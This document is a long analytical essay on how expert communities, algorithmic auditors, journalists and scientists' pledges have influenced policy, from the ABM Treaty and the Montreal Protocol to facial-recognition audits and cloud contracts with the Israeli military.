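Political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gave the standard account of epistemic communities in *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community is a network of experts, recognised as competent in their field, who share causal beliefs and policy aims and agree on how to judge evidence. A whole profession, such as economics, is too varied in its aims to qualify, though the Keynesians within it might. Unlike a lobby, Haas argues, an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its account of a problem.

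Haas's central claim is that governments often don't know what is in their own interest. When leaders face a problem they don't understand, often after a shock, they ask experts to explain it. The experts tell them what they stand to lose and rule out some options. Experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their ideas can outlast the original alarm. If their colleagues abroad do the same, negotiators from different countries start with a similar understanding of the problem and similar terms for discussing it.

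Haas also describes limits to experts' influence. Leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, and to have someone to blame if it fails. The distribution of power between states still constrains what experts can achieve. One study in the special issue, on the economists who planned the postwar economic order, found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from "the political whirl". That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use expert communities against concentrated power, because the subject is highly political.

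Cross (2013) observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on epistemic communities consisted of single case studies of groups of scientists. Such studies are weak evidence for the theory because they rarely show whether the outcome would have been different without the scientists.

### The argument against missile defence

American scientists and strategists came to think that anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, would make nuclear war more likely. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's case study of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, divides their argument into a claim about arms races and a claim about crises.

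In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 1,000 warheads, and either could destroy 80 percent of the other's by striking first. The victim would still have 200 left to retaliate with, which is enough to deter an attack. If each country also had 180 interceptors that never missed, they would stop 18 percent of a full attack by 1,000 warheads but 90 percent of a retaliation by 200, letting only 20 through. In a crisis, a leader might think 20 warheads survivable, and might also fear that the other side was making the same calculation.

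The defences would also give each country a reason to build more weapons. To be sure of landing 200 warheads after a first strike, a country would now need 380 to survive the strike. If a fifth survived, as before, the country would need 1,900 in total. So 180 interceptors on one side could lead the other to build 900 more warheads.

The argument assumes that nuclear weapons are meant to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. But Soviet military planners in the early 1960s still aimed to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, so they had less reason to care whether defences encouraged first strikes.

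### How the idea travelled

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), from the same special issue, traces how the idea spread from American experts to the US government and then to Moscow. One of the experts, Jerome Wiesner, had run the staff of a government study of nuclear defence, which convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life. He became President Kennedy's science adviser. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, also came to believe that missile defence would fuel an arms race.

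The link to Moscow ran partly through the Pugwash conferences, which Joseph Rotblat had helped to found. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical, but by the end of the year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. The evidence for this change comes from two Americans who met him before and after it, so it would be better to have his own account.

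Kubbig (1996) argues in *Communicators in the Cold War* that the big conferences needed smaller meetings alongside them. A US-Soviet study group, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for about ten years from the mid-1960s. Soviet scientists could read the American case against missile defence in journals, but those articles argued from American interests. In a small group, an American they had come to trust could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union.

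Some of the Soviet participants, or their superiors at the Academy of Sciences, had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to the officials in charge of arms control. Rani, who relies heavily on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, found little direct evidence that they used this access to argue against missile defence. Soviet secrecy might explain the lack of evidence. The Soviet government also watched its own delegates, and one of them was a KGB agent who may have reported the discussions to the top leadership and so helped to spread the scientists' argument.

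Official talks went badly at first. In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara explained over lunch why missile defences were destabilising. National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an American record of the talks, Kosygin was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Another National Security Archive document records Kosygin asking, in talks with the British, what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

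More than three years after Udaipur, the argument had not persuaded the Soviet premier, but it was circulating in Moscow. That August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained that opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that no diplomat could answer. A sympathetic physicist would have been useful to a diplomat in that position. The American who wrote up the conversation, in a record from the National Security Archive, inferred that the Soviet government had been debating the matter at length and that the military opposed an agreement.

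American leaders didn't simply follow their experts either. Johnson approved a limited defence system called Sentinel despite McNamara's doubts. The Army planned to put 13 of its 17 sites near major cities, where residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors. Gronlund describes how scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, gave local activists fact sheets and talks, so defence officials who came to brief the public met a well-informed and angry audience. The government cancelled Sentinel in March 1969 and replaced it with a system to protect missile silos. Here scientists influenced policy by informing the public, much as the younger atomic scientists had in 1945.

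Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one. An accompanying agreement froze the numbers of long-range missile launchers on land and at sea (Cameron, 2020).

### Would the treaty have happened anyway?

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Adler gives the experts a central role but also lists Soviet fear of America's technological lead, a desire to lock in equal status, and the hope of saving money. By 1972 Soviet defence projects had run into trouble. If Brezhnev's advisers had told him that the technology would not work, he gave up almost nothing by limiting it in a treaty, and he got the arms agreement he wanted.

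Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that Soviet leaders still had some faith in missile defence, which made the scientists' argument crucial. Soviet officials repeated the argument in public and in negotiations, but they might have adopted American language simply to make the talks easier, or learned the argument from American officials. Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro suggests that American officials were not very persuasive, though he might have come to accept their view without scientists' help.

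Historians have rival explanations of the American side too. The Carnegie Endowment's summary (2018) of James Cameron's book *The Double Game* describes three presidents struggling to reconcile their private convictions about the arms race with public demands. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that arms treaties have succeeded when they served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty appealed to people whether they wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the Soviet Union. On that account, the governments didn't need to share the experts' theory.

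A 50% chance that scientists were crucial to such a large decision would be impressive for any group of outsiders. But as a historian of arms control pointed out in commenting on Rani's study, this is the most famous case of its kind, and people remember it because it seemed to work. Rani replied that the study was meant to show how much unofficial diplomacy can achieve at its best, not what a typical meeting achieves. Funders therefore can't use it to estimate how many meetings achieve nothing.

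The treaty's effect on the arms race was also smaller than its supporters had hoped. National Institute for Public Policy (2021), which is critical of the treaty, cites a Soviet general who said the treaty freed resources for a new generation of missiles with several warheads each. Rani agrees that the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly, and thinks the treaty did more good by improving relations between the two countries. The treaty lasted until the US withdrew in 2002.

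For thirty years, each government accepted a limit that it could not lawfully remove without giving the other notice. The limit acted as a check between two very powerful states, but within each state the same few people still controlled the weapons.

### Ozone and the chemical industry

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they soon strengthened the agreement to phase them out.

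Haas treats the atmospheric scientists and their allies in government as an epistemic community that framed the problem and proposed specific policies. The rival explanation is that the chemical industry changed sides. DuPont, the largest producer, could hope to sell substitutes, and American firms preferred a global rule to a national one that didn't apply to their foreign competitors. The main US industry group endorsed international limits in 1986, a year before the protocol.

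The two explanations overlap. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and revived it when regulation looked likely again. The science helped create the threat of regulation, which helped create the market for substitutes. Without that science, DuPont would have had little reason to replace a product that sold well. The industry would probably have fought regulation much harder if it had not expected substitutes.

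The Montreal Protocol also gave experts a lasting role, because governments have to review its limits at least every four years using new scientific assessments. Governments could therefore start with a modest agreement and tighten it later. But DuPont only had to switch to selling substitute products, whereas limits on concentrated power require a company or government to give up some control over other people, with nothing to replace it.

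### Biologists who gave opposite advice

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, began advising the US arms control agency in 1963. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre, he heard that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. He concluded instead that the US, which already had nuclear weapons, had nothing to gain from developing a cheap alternative that poorer enemies could copy.

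Meselson organised scientists against the US biological weapons programme, and in 1969 he sent papers to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become Nixon's national security adviser. That November Nixon renounced biological weapons. The military also doubted that the weapons were useful, and Nixon was under attack for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, so renouncing germ weapons let him look restrained without giving up much. Meselson probably helped make the renunciation so complete, but it is harder to say whether Nixon would have kept the weapons without him.

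In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Around the same time Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, was urging his government to apply the new molecular biology to weapons. Soviet genetics had suffered for decades under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist backed by Stalin, and military money offered a way to catch up. The resulting secret programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention did not provide for inspections, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

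Ovchinnikov had recognised competence, a clear causal argument and access to top leaders, which are what an expert needs to be influential under the theory. Haas could answer that Ovchinnikov and Meselson did not belong to the same epistemic community, because members must by definition share values as well as knowledge. But that makes the theory less useful for predicting what experts will do. Governments can also choose which experts to listen to, and they may choose those who offer them a weapon.

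### Asilomar: scientists restrain themselves

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to its risks. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, issued rules that bound the researchers it funded.

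The scientists at Asilomar succeeded quickly because they ran the laboratories themselves and didn't have to persuade a head of state. There were few of them, nearly all depended on the same kind of public money, and the technique had hardly any commercial users yet. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) cites Asilomar as evidence that a research community has more influence on policy when it works together. That seems right, but control of the laboratories probably mattered at least as much as unity.

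At Asilomar, a small group also decided for everyone else. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Self-regulation helped biologists avoid a federal law, but people who lived near their laboratories had no say. An outside check came in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research there until a panel of residents had reviewed it. The panel let the work resume with extra precautions.

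AI researchers returned to Asilomar in 2017 and drew up a set of principles, which several thousand of them signed. By then AI companies controlled much of the most advanced research, and no single funder could make the principles binding. A boycott the following year was closer to the original Asilomar effort, because the researchers were withholding their own help. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 50 researchers refused to collaborate with a South Korean university over its reported work with an arms company on autonomous weapons. The university soon made clear that it would not develop such weapons, although the arms company could still look for help elsewhere.

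### Expert bodies on AI

The International AI Safety Report is the most developed attempt to build a common scientific view of AI. It summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it. The first full edition appeared in early 2025, with 96 expert contributors and an advisory panel that included people nominated by 30 countries. A second edition followed in February 2026.

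The International AI Safety Report has given governments some of the terms they use to debate AI. California's working group took the phrase "evidence dilemma" from it. The 2025 edition also recorded broad agreement that the risk of releasing a model openly should be measured as "marginal" risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Shaping how governments frame a problem is an early step in Haas's account of how expert communities influence policy. Neither edition of the report has yet led to an agreement comparable to the Montreal Protocol.

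The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's task is to write annual summaries of research for a dialogue between governments, without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. It has no power over governments, and the United States, which has the leading AI labs, has rejected it from the start.

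Rishi Bommasani, the lead author of the California report, thinks AI policy still lacks a process for forming scientific consensus. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes summarising evidence from forming a consensus, which takes repeated discussion among people who disagree. He proposes that NeurIPS, an annual AI conference with over 16,000 attendees in 2024, lead this process. It could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after. So far this is a proposal, and Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business.

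Bommasani takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. Its authors argue until they agree or else describe their disagreement in standard terms for uncertainty. Governments then review the summary line by line, and scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. This review gives governments a stake in the result. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that seeking consensus favours outcomes experts can quantify, and so plays down extreme ones. An AI-assisted coup has never happened, so experts writing a report this way would probably have little to say about it.

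None of these efforts focuses mainly on concentrated power. The first edition of the safety report had a section on market concentration, which covered the danger that many sectors might depend on a few companies' models. In the second edition, the discussion of risks to society at large covers only jobs and human autonomy. The UN panel excludes military matters, which include some of the most serious ways a state could use AI to escape checks on its power. Bommasani suggests starting with which tests of AI models to trust and how to set regulatory thresholds, and deliberately avoids broader questions such as whether governments should regulate AI now. NeurIPS would also find it hard to address the power of AI companies because it depends heavily on their money. Bommasani thinks its existing conflict-of-interest rules could handle this, but those rules were designed for reviewing papers.

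### Do AI experts agree enough?

Belfield took five conditions for expert influence from Cross's work and judged that AI researchers largely met them. His main example was the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. The campaign had put these weapons on the UN's agenda, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had since signed an open letter expressing concern about them, but the campaign had not won a ban. He expected the researchers' opportunity for influence to shrink as positions hardened, and left open whether the researchers would stay united.

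| Condition | AI in 2020, according to Belfield | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically prominent | Met | Still met |
| Experts can reach decision-makers | Met | Mixed: many governments listen, but the US opposes the UN panel |
| There is good data, and the experts' aims suit existing institutions | Mostly met, but no data on harm from autonomous weapons | Partly met: little data on who uses AI models and for what |
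| Policy is at an early or technical stage | Met | Less so, since the EU and California have laws |
| Experts are more united than their opponents | Fairly well met, with doubts about military work | Doubtful |

The last condition has probably weakened most. Bommasani notes that some experts have forecast that AI would displace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. He says the disagreement is greatest over extreme risks, but replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC spent years working on their disagreements. However, climate scientists were studying one physical system, and new measurements could settle many of their disputes, whereas new AI models keep changing what AI researchers are arguing about.

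Experts may not need to agree completely to influence policy. Adler found that the arms control experts were several factions with enough common ground to oppose their rivals. Stix and Maas recommend a similar approach for AI, an "incompletely theorized agreement", which is a term from constitutional law for people supporting the same measure for different reasons. A researcher who worries about biased welfare software and one who worries about coups could both support a right for outsiders to inspect AI systems. Stix and Maas warn that policymakers may otherwise see a divided field as a set of interest groups. They give the example of nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two prominent scientists in 2003 came to define the field and deprived it of a chance to shape policy.

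Unity among experts would help less where a government already knows what it wants. In Haas's account, experts gain influence when decision-makers are uncertain about their own interests. Soviet leaders could come to see missile defence as bad for their country, and DuPont could come to see a CFC ban as tolerable. A ruler who wants AI to monitor the opposition already understands the technology's effects well enough, and a consensus report confirming that it works might encourage its use.

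Expert communities that work across borders have better prospects of influencing policy where powerful governments fear what AI might lead their rivals to do. One candidate is the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, where a false alarm could start a war that destroys both sides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, where some participants wanted clear limits on such uses. They also noticed that policymakers often didn't understand current models, and that AI developers often didn't understand nuclear operations. By contrast, the arms control experts of the 1960s had spent years working on both the weapons and the policy before they tried to persuade anyone in Moscow.

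## Publishing evidence of harmful uses

An international expert panel needs governments to set it up and read its reports, but two researchers can test a commercial AI product by themselves with a set of photographs and ordinary customer accounts. Researchers call this kind of outside test, which looks for errors or harms in a system already in use, an algorithmic audit.

An audit can change what an organisation does even if nobody there agrees with the auditor. The auditor measures a particular harm in a system that people already use and publishes the result with the vendor's name. Customers may then cancel, lawyers may quote the figures in court, and legislators may hold hearings, until the vendor or its customer decides that changing is better than carrying on. An unnamed vendor wouldn't lose customers, because they wouldn't know the audit was about its system. Naming several rivals together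 adds competitive pressure, because once one of them fixes the fault, the others look worse.

Facial recognition is the best-documented case, partly because the auditors went back to check whether anything had changed.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. A product could score well on the existing test photographs while failing badly on some groups. In one US government set, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women, so getting a third of them wrong would add 1.5 percentage points to a product's overall error rate.

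Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries that had many women in parliament and together covered a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale, which the researchers split in half into "lighter" and "darker". They ran the test in April and May 2017.

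| Error rate, 2017 | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The first column looks respectable. The second is much worse, given that tossing a coin would produce an error rate of 50 percent.

The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the range of skin tones was widest. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. The South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors for that group is weak evidence, but all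 three products again did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the vendors' training photographs, so skin colour itself may not be the cause.

In December 2017 they sent the companies a copy of the paper with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. Security researchers disclose software flaws in a similar way, so that the vendor has time to fix them before they become public.

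### Named and unnamed companies

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions by then.

| Error rate for darker women | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% (calculated) |
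| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% (calculated) |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

It is tempting to compare only the last column, where the named companies do better. But that comparison ignores where each company started. The calculation that would isolate the effect of naming is:

effect of naming = average improvement of named companies − average improvement of unnamed companies

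The first term is about 22.5 points. The second is unknown because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how fast those two companies were improving. Perhaps the whole industry was improving at the same rate, and Amazon and Kairos had started further back.

But that explanation has limits. To have improved by 22.5 points, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 54 percent, which is worse than guessing. If both unnamed companies instead started at 34.7 percent, the worst rate in the first audit, they improved by about 8 points on average, which leaves roughly 15 points attributable to naming. The starting point is a guess, but only a rather extreme guess would eliminate the effect of naming.

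The bigger problem is that the companies were not a random sample. Buolamwini and Gebru chose theirs partly for market share and large investments in AI, and such companies might have upgraded faster anyway. IBM released its new version only 66 days after the advance notice, so it may have started work on it before then. Kairos was included in the follow-up because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so that audit had already influenced it. With only five companies, one unusual firm can also change an average substantially.

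There is also some direct evidence that Gender Shades influenced the companies. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and the biggest improvement came for the group the audit had singled out, though this is partly because lighter-skinned men had almost no errors left to remove. The audit very probably hastened the repairs, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

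The companies might also have tuned their products to this one test. They did not have the photographs, but the paper explained how to rebuild the set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 percent. Most of that difference seems to be because IBM counted only the answers that its product gave with a confidence score of at least 99 percent.

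### From error rates to bans

Police usually want to identify a suspect, which is a different task from classifying a face as male or female, and an algorithm that gets better at one doesn't necessarily get better at the other. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including on whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

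The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already made the point in a way legislators would notice when it found in 2018 that Amazon's Rekognition service matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mugshots (Fortune, 2020). Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence setting too low for police work. The objection has some merit and shows a limit of such audits, since testers can measure the product on sale without learning which settings a police department uses.

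Amazon shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to the FBI and other agencies. In 2019, San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned their own departments from using the technology. The AI Now Institute calls audits "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy" about AI's harms, which seems fair, although the ACLU's campaign for local control of police surveillance began before Gender Shades. Critics had concerns besides accuracy. When Orlando's police ended a trial of Rekognition in June 2018, the critics described in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* (Detrick, 2018) were mainly worried about mass surveillance.

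The companies acted in June 2020, within weeks of the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. The audit had come out more than two years earlier, so the protests determined the timing. This fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows, since the auditors had already prepared the argument when the protests made companies receptive to it.

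### What became of the promises

| Company | June 2020 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and shut down its service | In 2023 it took a contract for a British Home Office system that includes face matching, which it said was not for mass surveillance |
| Amazon | Paused police use for a year | The pause continues, with a narrow scope |
| Microsoft | Refused to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology | Congress has passed no such law |

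Amazon said in 2020 that a one-year pause might give Congress time to write rules. Congress did not write them, and in 2021 Amazon extended the pause without giving a reason or an end date, according to the Associated Press. In September 2026, lawmakers reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using the technology. The bill had not advanced beyond introduction when Biometric Update's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* described it.

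Amazon's pause is narrower than it appears: it stops police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. When the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the disclosure did not show a breach, since the service has many features that do not involve faces. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to UK police despite the pause. Amazon has denied this, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

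A case in St. Louis tests whether the pause prevented the police searches it was meant to stop. In December 2020, six months after the pause began, attackers beat a security guard at a railway station. Police later ran a blurry image of a masked suspect through a facial recognition system, which returned Christopher Gatlin as one possible match. Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail before the case against him collapsed. He has sued Amazon, alleging that the system used Rekognition. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*, Amazon replied that its terms forbid such searches, and that it does not know how the police used the service because it doesn't look at customers' content without their agreement. If Gatlin is right about the software, the pause failed to protect him even though it was in force the whole time he was in jail.

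### A better product can mean more surveillance

Gender Shades led fairly directly to more accurate software. That does not mean it reduced surveillance, and fixing the errors can work against that goal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city scans 100,000 faces a day against a list of wanted people, and one innocent person in 1,000 sets off a false alert. That makes about 100 false alerts a day, as many as its officers can check. Embarrassed by an audit, the vendor cuts the rate to one in 10,000. The city could keep the same cameras and have 10 false alerts a day. Or it could install ten times as many cameras and scan a million faces, which would bring false alerts back to 100. It would then stop as many innocent people as before the audit and watch ten times as many people.

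Correcting the faults in a system can also cause harm. To address the faults that the audit had found, IBM assembled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The people in the photographs had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

Fixing a product's errors also removes an argument against it. While the product is inaccurate, people who object to wrongful arrests and people who object to being watched can campaign together. Once it works, the vendor has satisfied the first group, and the second can no longer cite error rates. The second group's complaint is more relevant to concentrated power, because better accuracy puts no new check on whoever runs the system.

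Evidence about who uses a system, and for what, avoids this problem. In November 2026 San Diego's council voted unanimously to end police authorisation for licence-plate readers made by Flock Safety, five months after a majority had voted to keep them. News had come out that police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. The police denied any misuse and pointed to 706 arrests, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). Nobody had claimed that the cameras misread plates, so more accurate cameras would not have answered the complaint. San Diego also reviews its surveillance technology every year, so the council only needed to bring forward a vote that was already due. However, the cameras stay up until the city and Flock agree on their removal.

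The same kind of evidence has had different results elsewhere. San Francisco's police found that out-of-state and federal agencies had improperly searched their plate-reader data. The city kept the cameras but cut police access to the data from 12 months to 30 days, according to CBS News' *San Francisco tightens rules on automated license plate reader cameras*. An audit that finds no misuse doesn't necessarily settle whether a city should have the system at all. ABC15's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban police use* reports that the council in Tempe, Arizona, banned the readers, with some exceptions, although audits had found no misuse by the city's officers. The member who proposed the ban objected to private companies making money from people's movements.

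Police can also get round a rule that covers only one technology. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition is still in force, but in 2026 its police paid $198,000 for three years of BriefCam, software that searches hours of video. Their version leaves out facial recognition, but watchdogs say in Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech* that it can pick people out by other traits, such as height, gender and race.

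Milwaukee's police had no facial recognition of their own and asked other agencies to run searches for them. Members of the city's police oversight commission were annoyed to discover this, and one also cited the $300,000 that Detroit had paid over a wrongful arrest. The department stopped using facial recognition the day after more than three hours of hostile public testimony. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) makes clear that the commission was ready to order a halt otherwise. Seven months later, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reported that cases involving the earlier searches were still going through the courts.

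### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Journalists, like auditors, can expose harmful uses of software, and they can do it without testing the software. In 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that an Israeli military surveillance system had collected nearly all Palestinian phone calls and stored them on Microsoft's cloud. *‘Data is Power, Control’*, published by the openly partisan Palestine Chronicle, summarises the reporting.

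Microsoft opened an inquiry, relying on its own accounts, internal documents, emails and messages, along with records of how much storage and which AI services the customer had used. It did not read the customer's files. In September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, and it switched off specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions belonging to Israel's defence ministry but continued to provide other services.

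The case that exposure caused this is strong, because the inquiry followed the articles, examined their allegations and led the company to cut off the services concerned. Employees had also been protesting about the company's Israeli contracts, so the press was not the only source of pressure. Press reports don't always lead to a cut-off. In 2024 +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army kept some intelligence from its mass surveillance of Gaza on Amazon's servers. That story, which Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data* summarises, drew on a colonel's presentation and on sources that included seven Israeli intelligence officers. Amazon was still hosting large amounts of Israeli military data in late 2026.

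Microsoft's decision changed what the company supplied, but the surveillance may have continued because the military had other suppliers. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024, after telling Amazon that it planned to use Rekognition. Amazon answered that it had no "visibility" into what customers do on its cloud. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* points out that Microsoft had been able to investigate without such visibility.

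Amazon may have less freedom to act on what it finds. The Guardian and Arab News' *Millions of Palestinians’ photos uploaded by Israel to Amazon facial recognition platform* report that the 2021 contract under which Amazon and Google serve the Israeli government stops them from suspending the service even when a customer breaks their terms. Israel reportedly wanted this partly so that public pressure could not make the companies withdraw. If so, it anticipated this kind of exposure and wrote the contract to defeat it. The reports do not establish that Amazon broke its own policies, or that it has no legal way to stop a particular use.

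### Access, legal protection and someone to shame

Gender Shades was possible because anyone could open an account with the three vendors and submit photographs. Auditors have much less evidence when a system runs only inside a welfare office or a police station. They depend on public records, court cases, or logs that the agency chooses to release. San Francisco learned of the improper searches only because its police checked their own logs.

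Testers also need protection from the companies they test. Researchers in the United States who break a company's terms of service risk a ban or a lawsuit, and they have also faced the threat of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Two rulings have reduced the threat of prosecution. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that researchers who planned to use fake accounts to test job websites for discrimination would not commit a crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly in another case the following year. Neither ruling stops a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract. The safe harbour missing from California's SB 53 could have helped protect researchers from those actions.

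Finally, publicity can change a harmful use only if someone with the power to change it cares about the publicity. Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, sells to households who can cancel, and in February 2026 it dropped a planned link with Flock after weeks of complaints and a badly received Super Bowl advertisement. Ring said the work would have taken too much time and money, Brown (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Ring cancels controversial partnership with tech company Flock amid privacy concerns*. That may be true, but the timing suggests that the publicity mattered too. City councillors also have reason to care about publicity because they face elections. An intelligence agency has less reason to, since it has no customers to lose and its own government may approve of what the critics object to.

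Classified use prevents all of this. Outsiders cannot buy an account on a secret system, anyone who publishes its error rates may go to prison, and the public cannot shame a buyer it has never heard of. Even the leak about the Israeli military's photographs revealed too little for anyone to run a study like Gender Shades on the system. The photographs went to a part of Amazon's cloud whose most sensitive military material sits in a secured "walled garden", and the leaked files do not establish what accuracy threshold the military applied or whether a person reviewed the matches, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon*.

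The Microsoft case is a partial exception, because exposure worked even though the military's use was secret. It worked through the supplier, which had a public reputation, its own business records and a contract that let it act. Critics have much less leverage over a firm that sells only to defence ministries or has signed away its right to withdraw. Even in Microsoft's case, the journalists needed people with inside knowledge who were willing to talk.

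## Pressure by researchers inside AI companies

Employees who object to what customers do with their company's technology can tell a journalist or refuse to build it. One of the largest organised refusals by scientists began in 1985, when the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was offering money to universities. This research programme resulted from President Reagan's 1983 call for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

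### The physicists' pledge

Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois, circulated a pledge not to seek or accept SDI funds. 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed it by May 1986, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57 percent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed.

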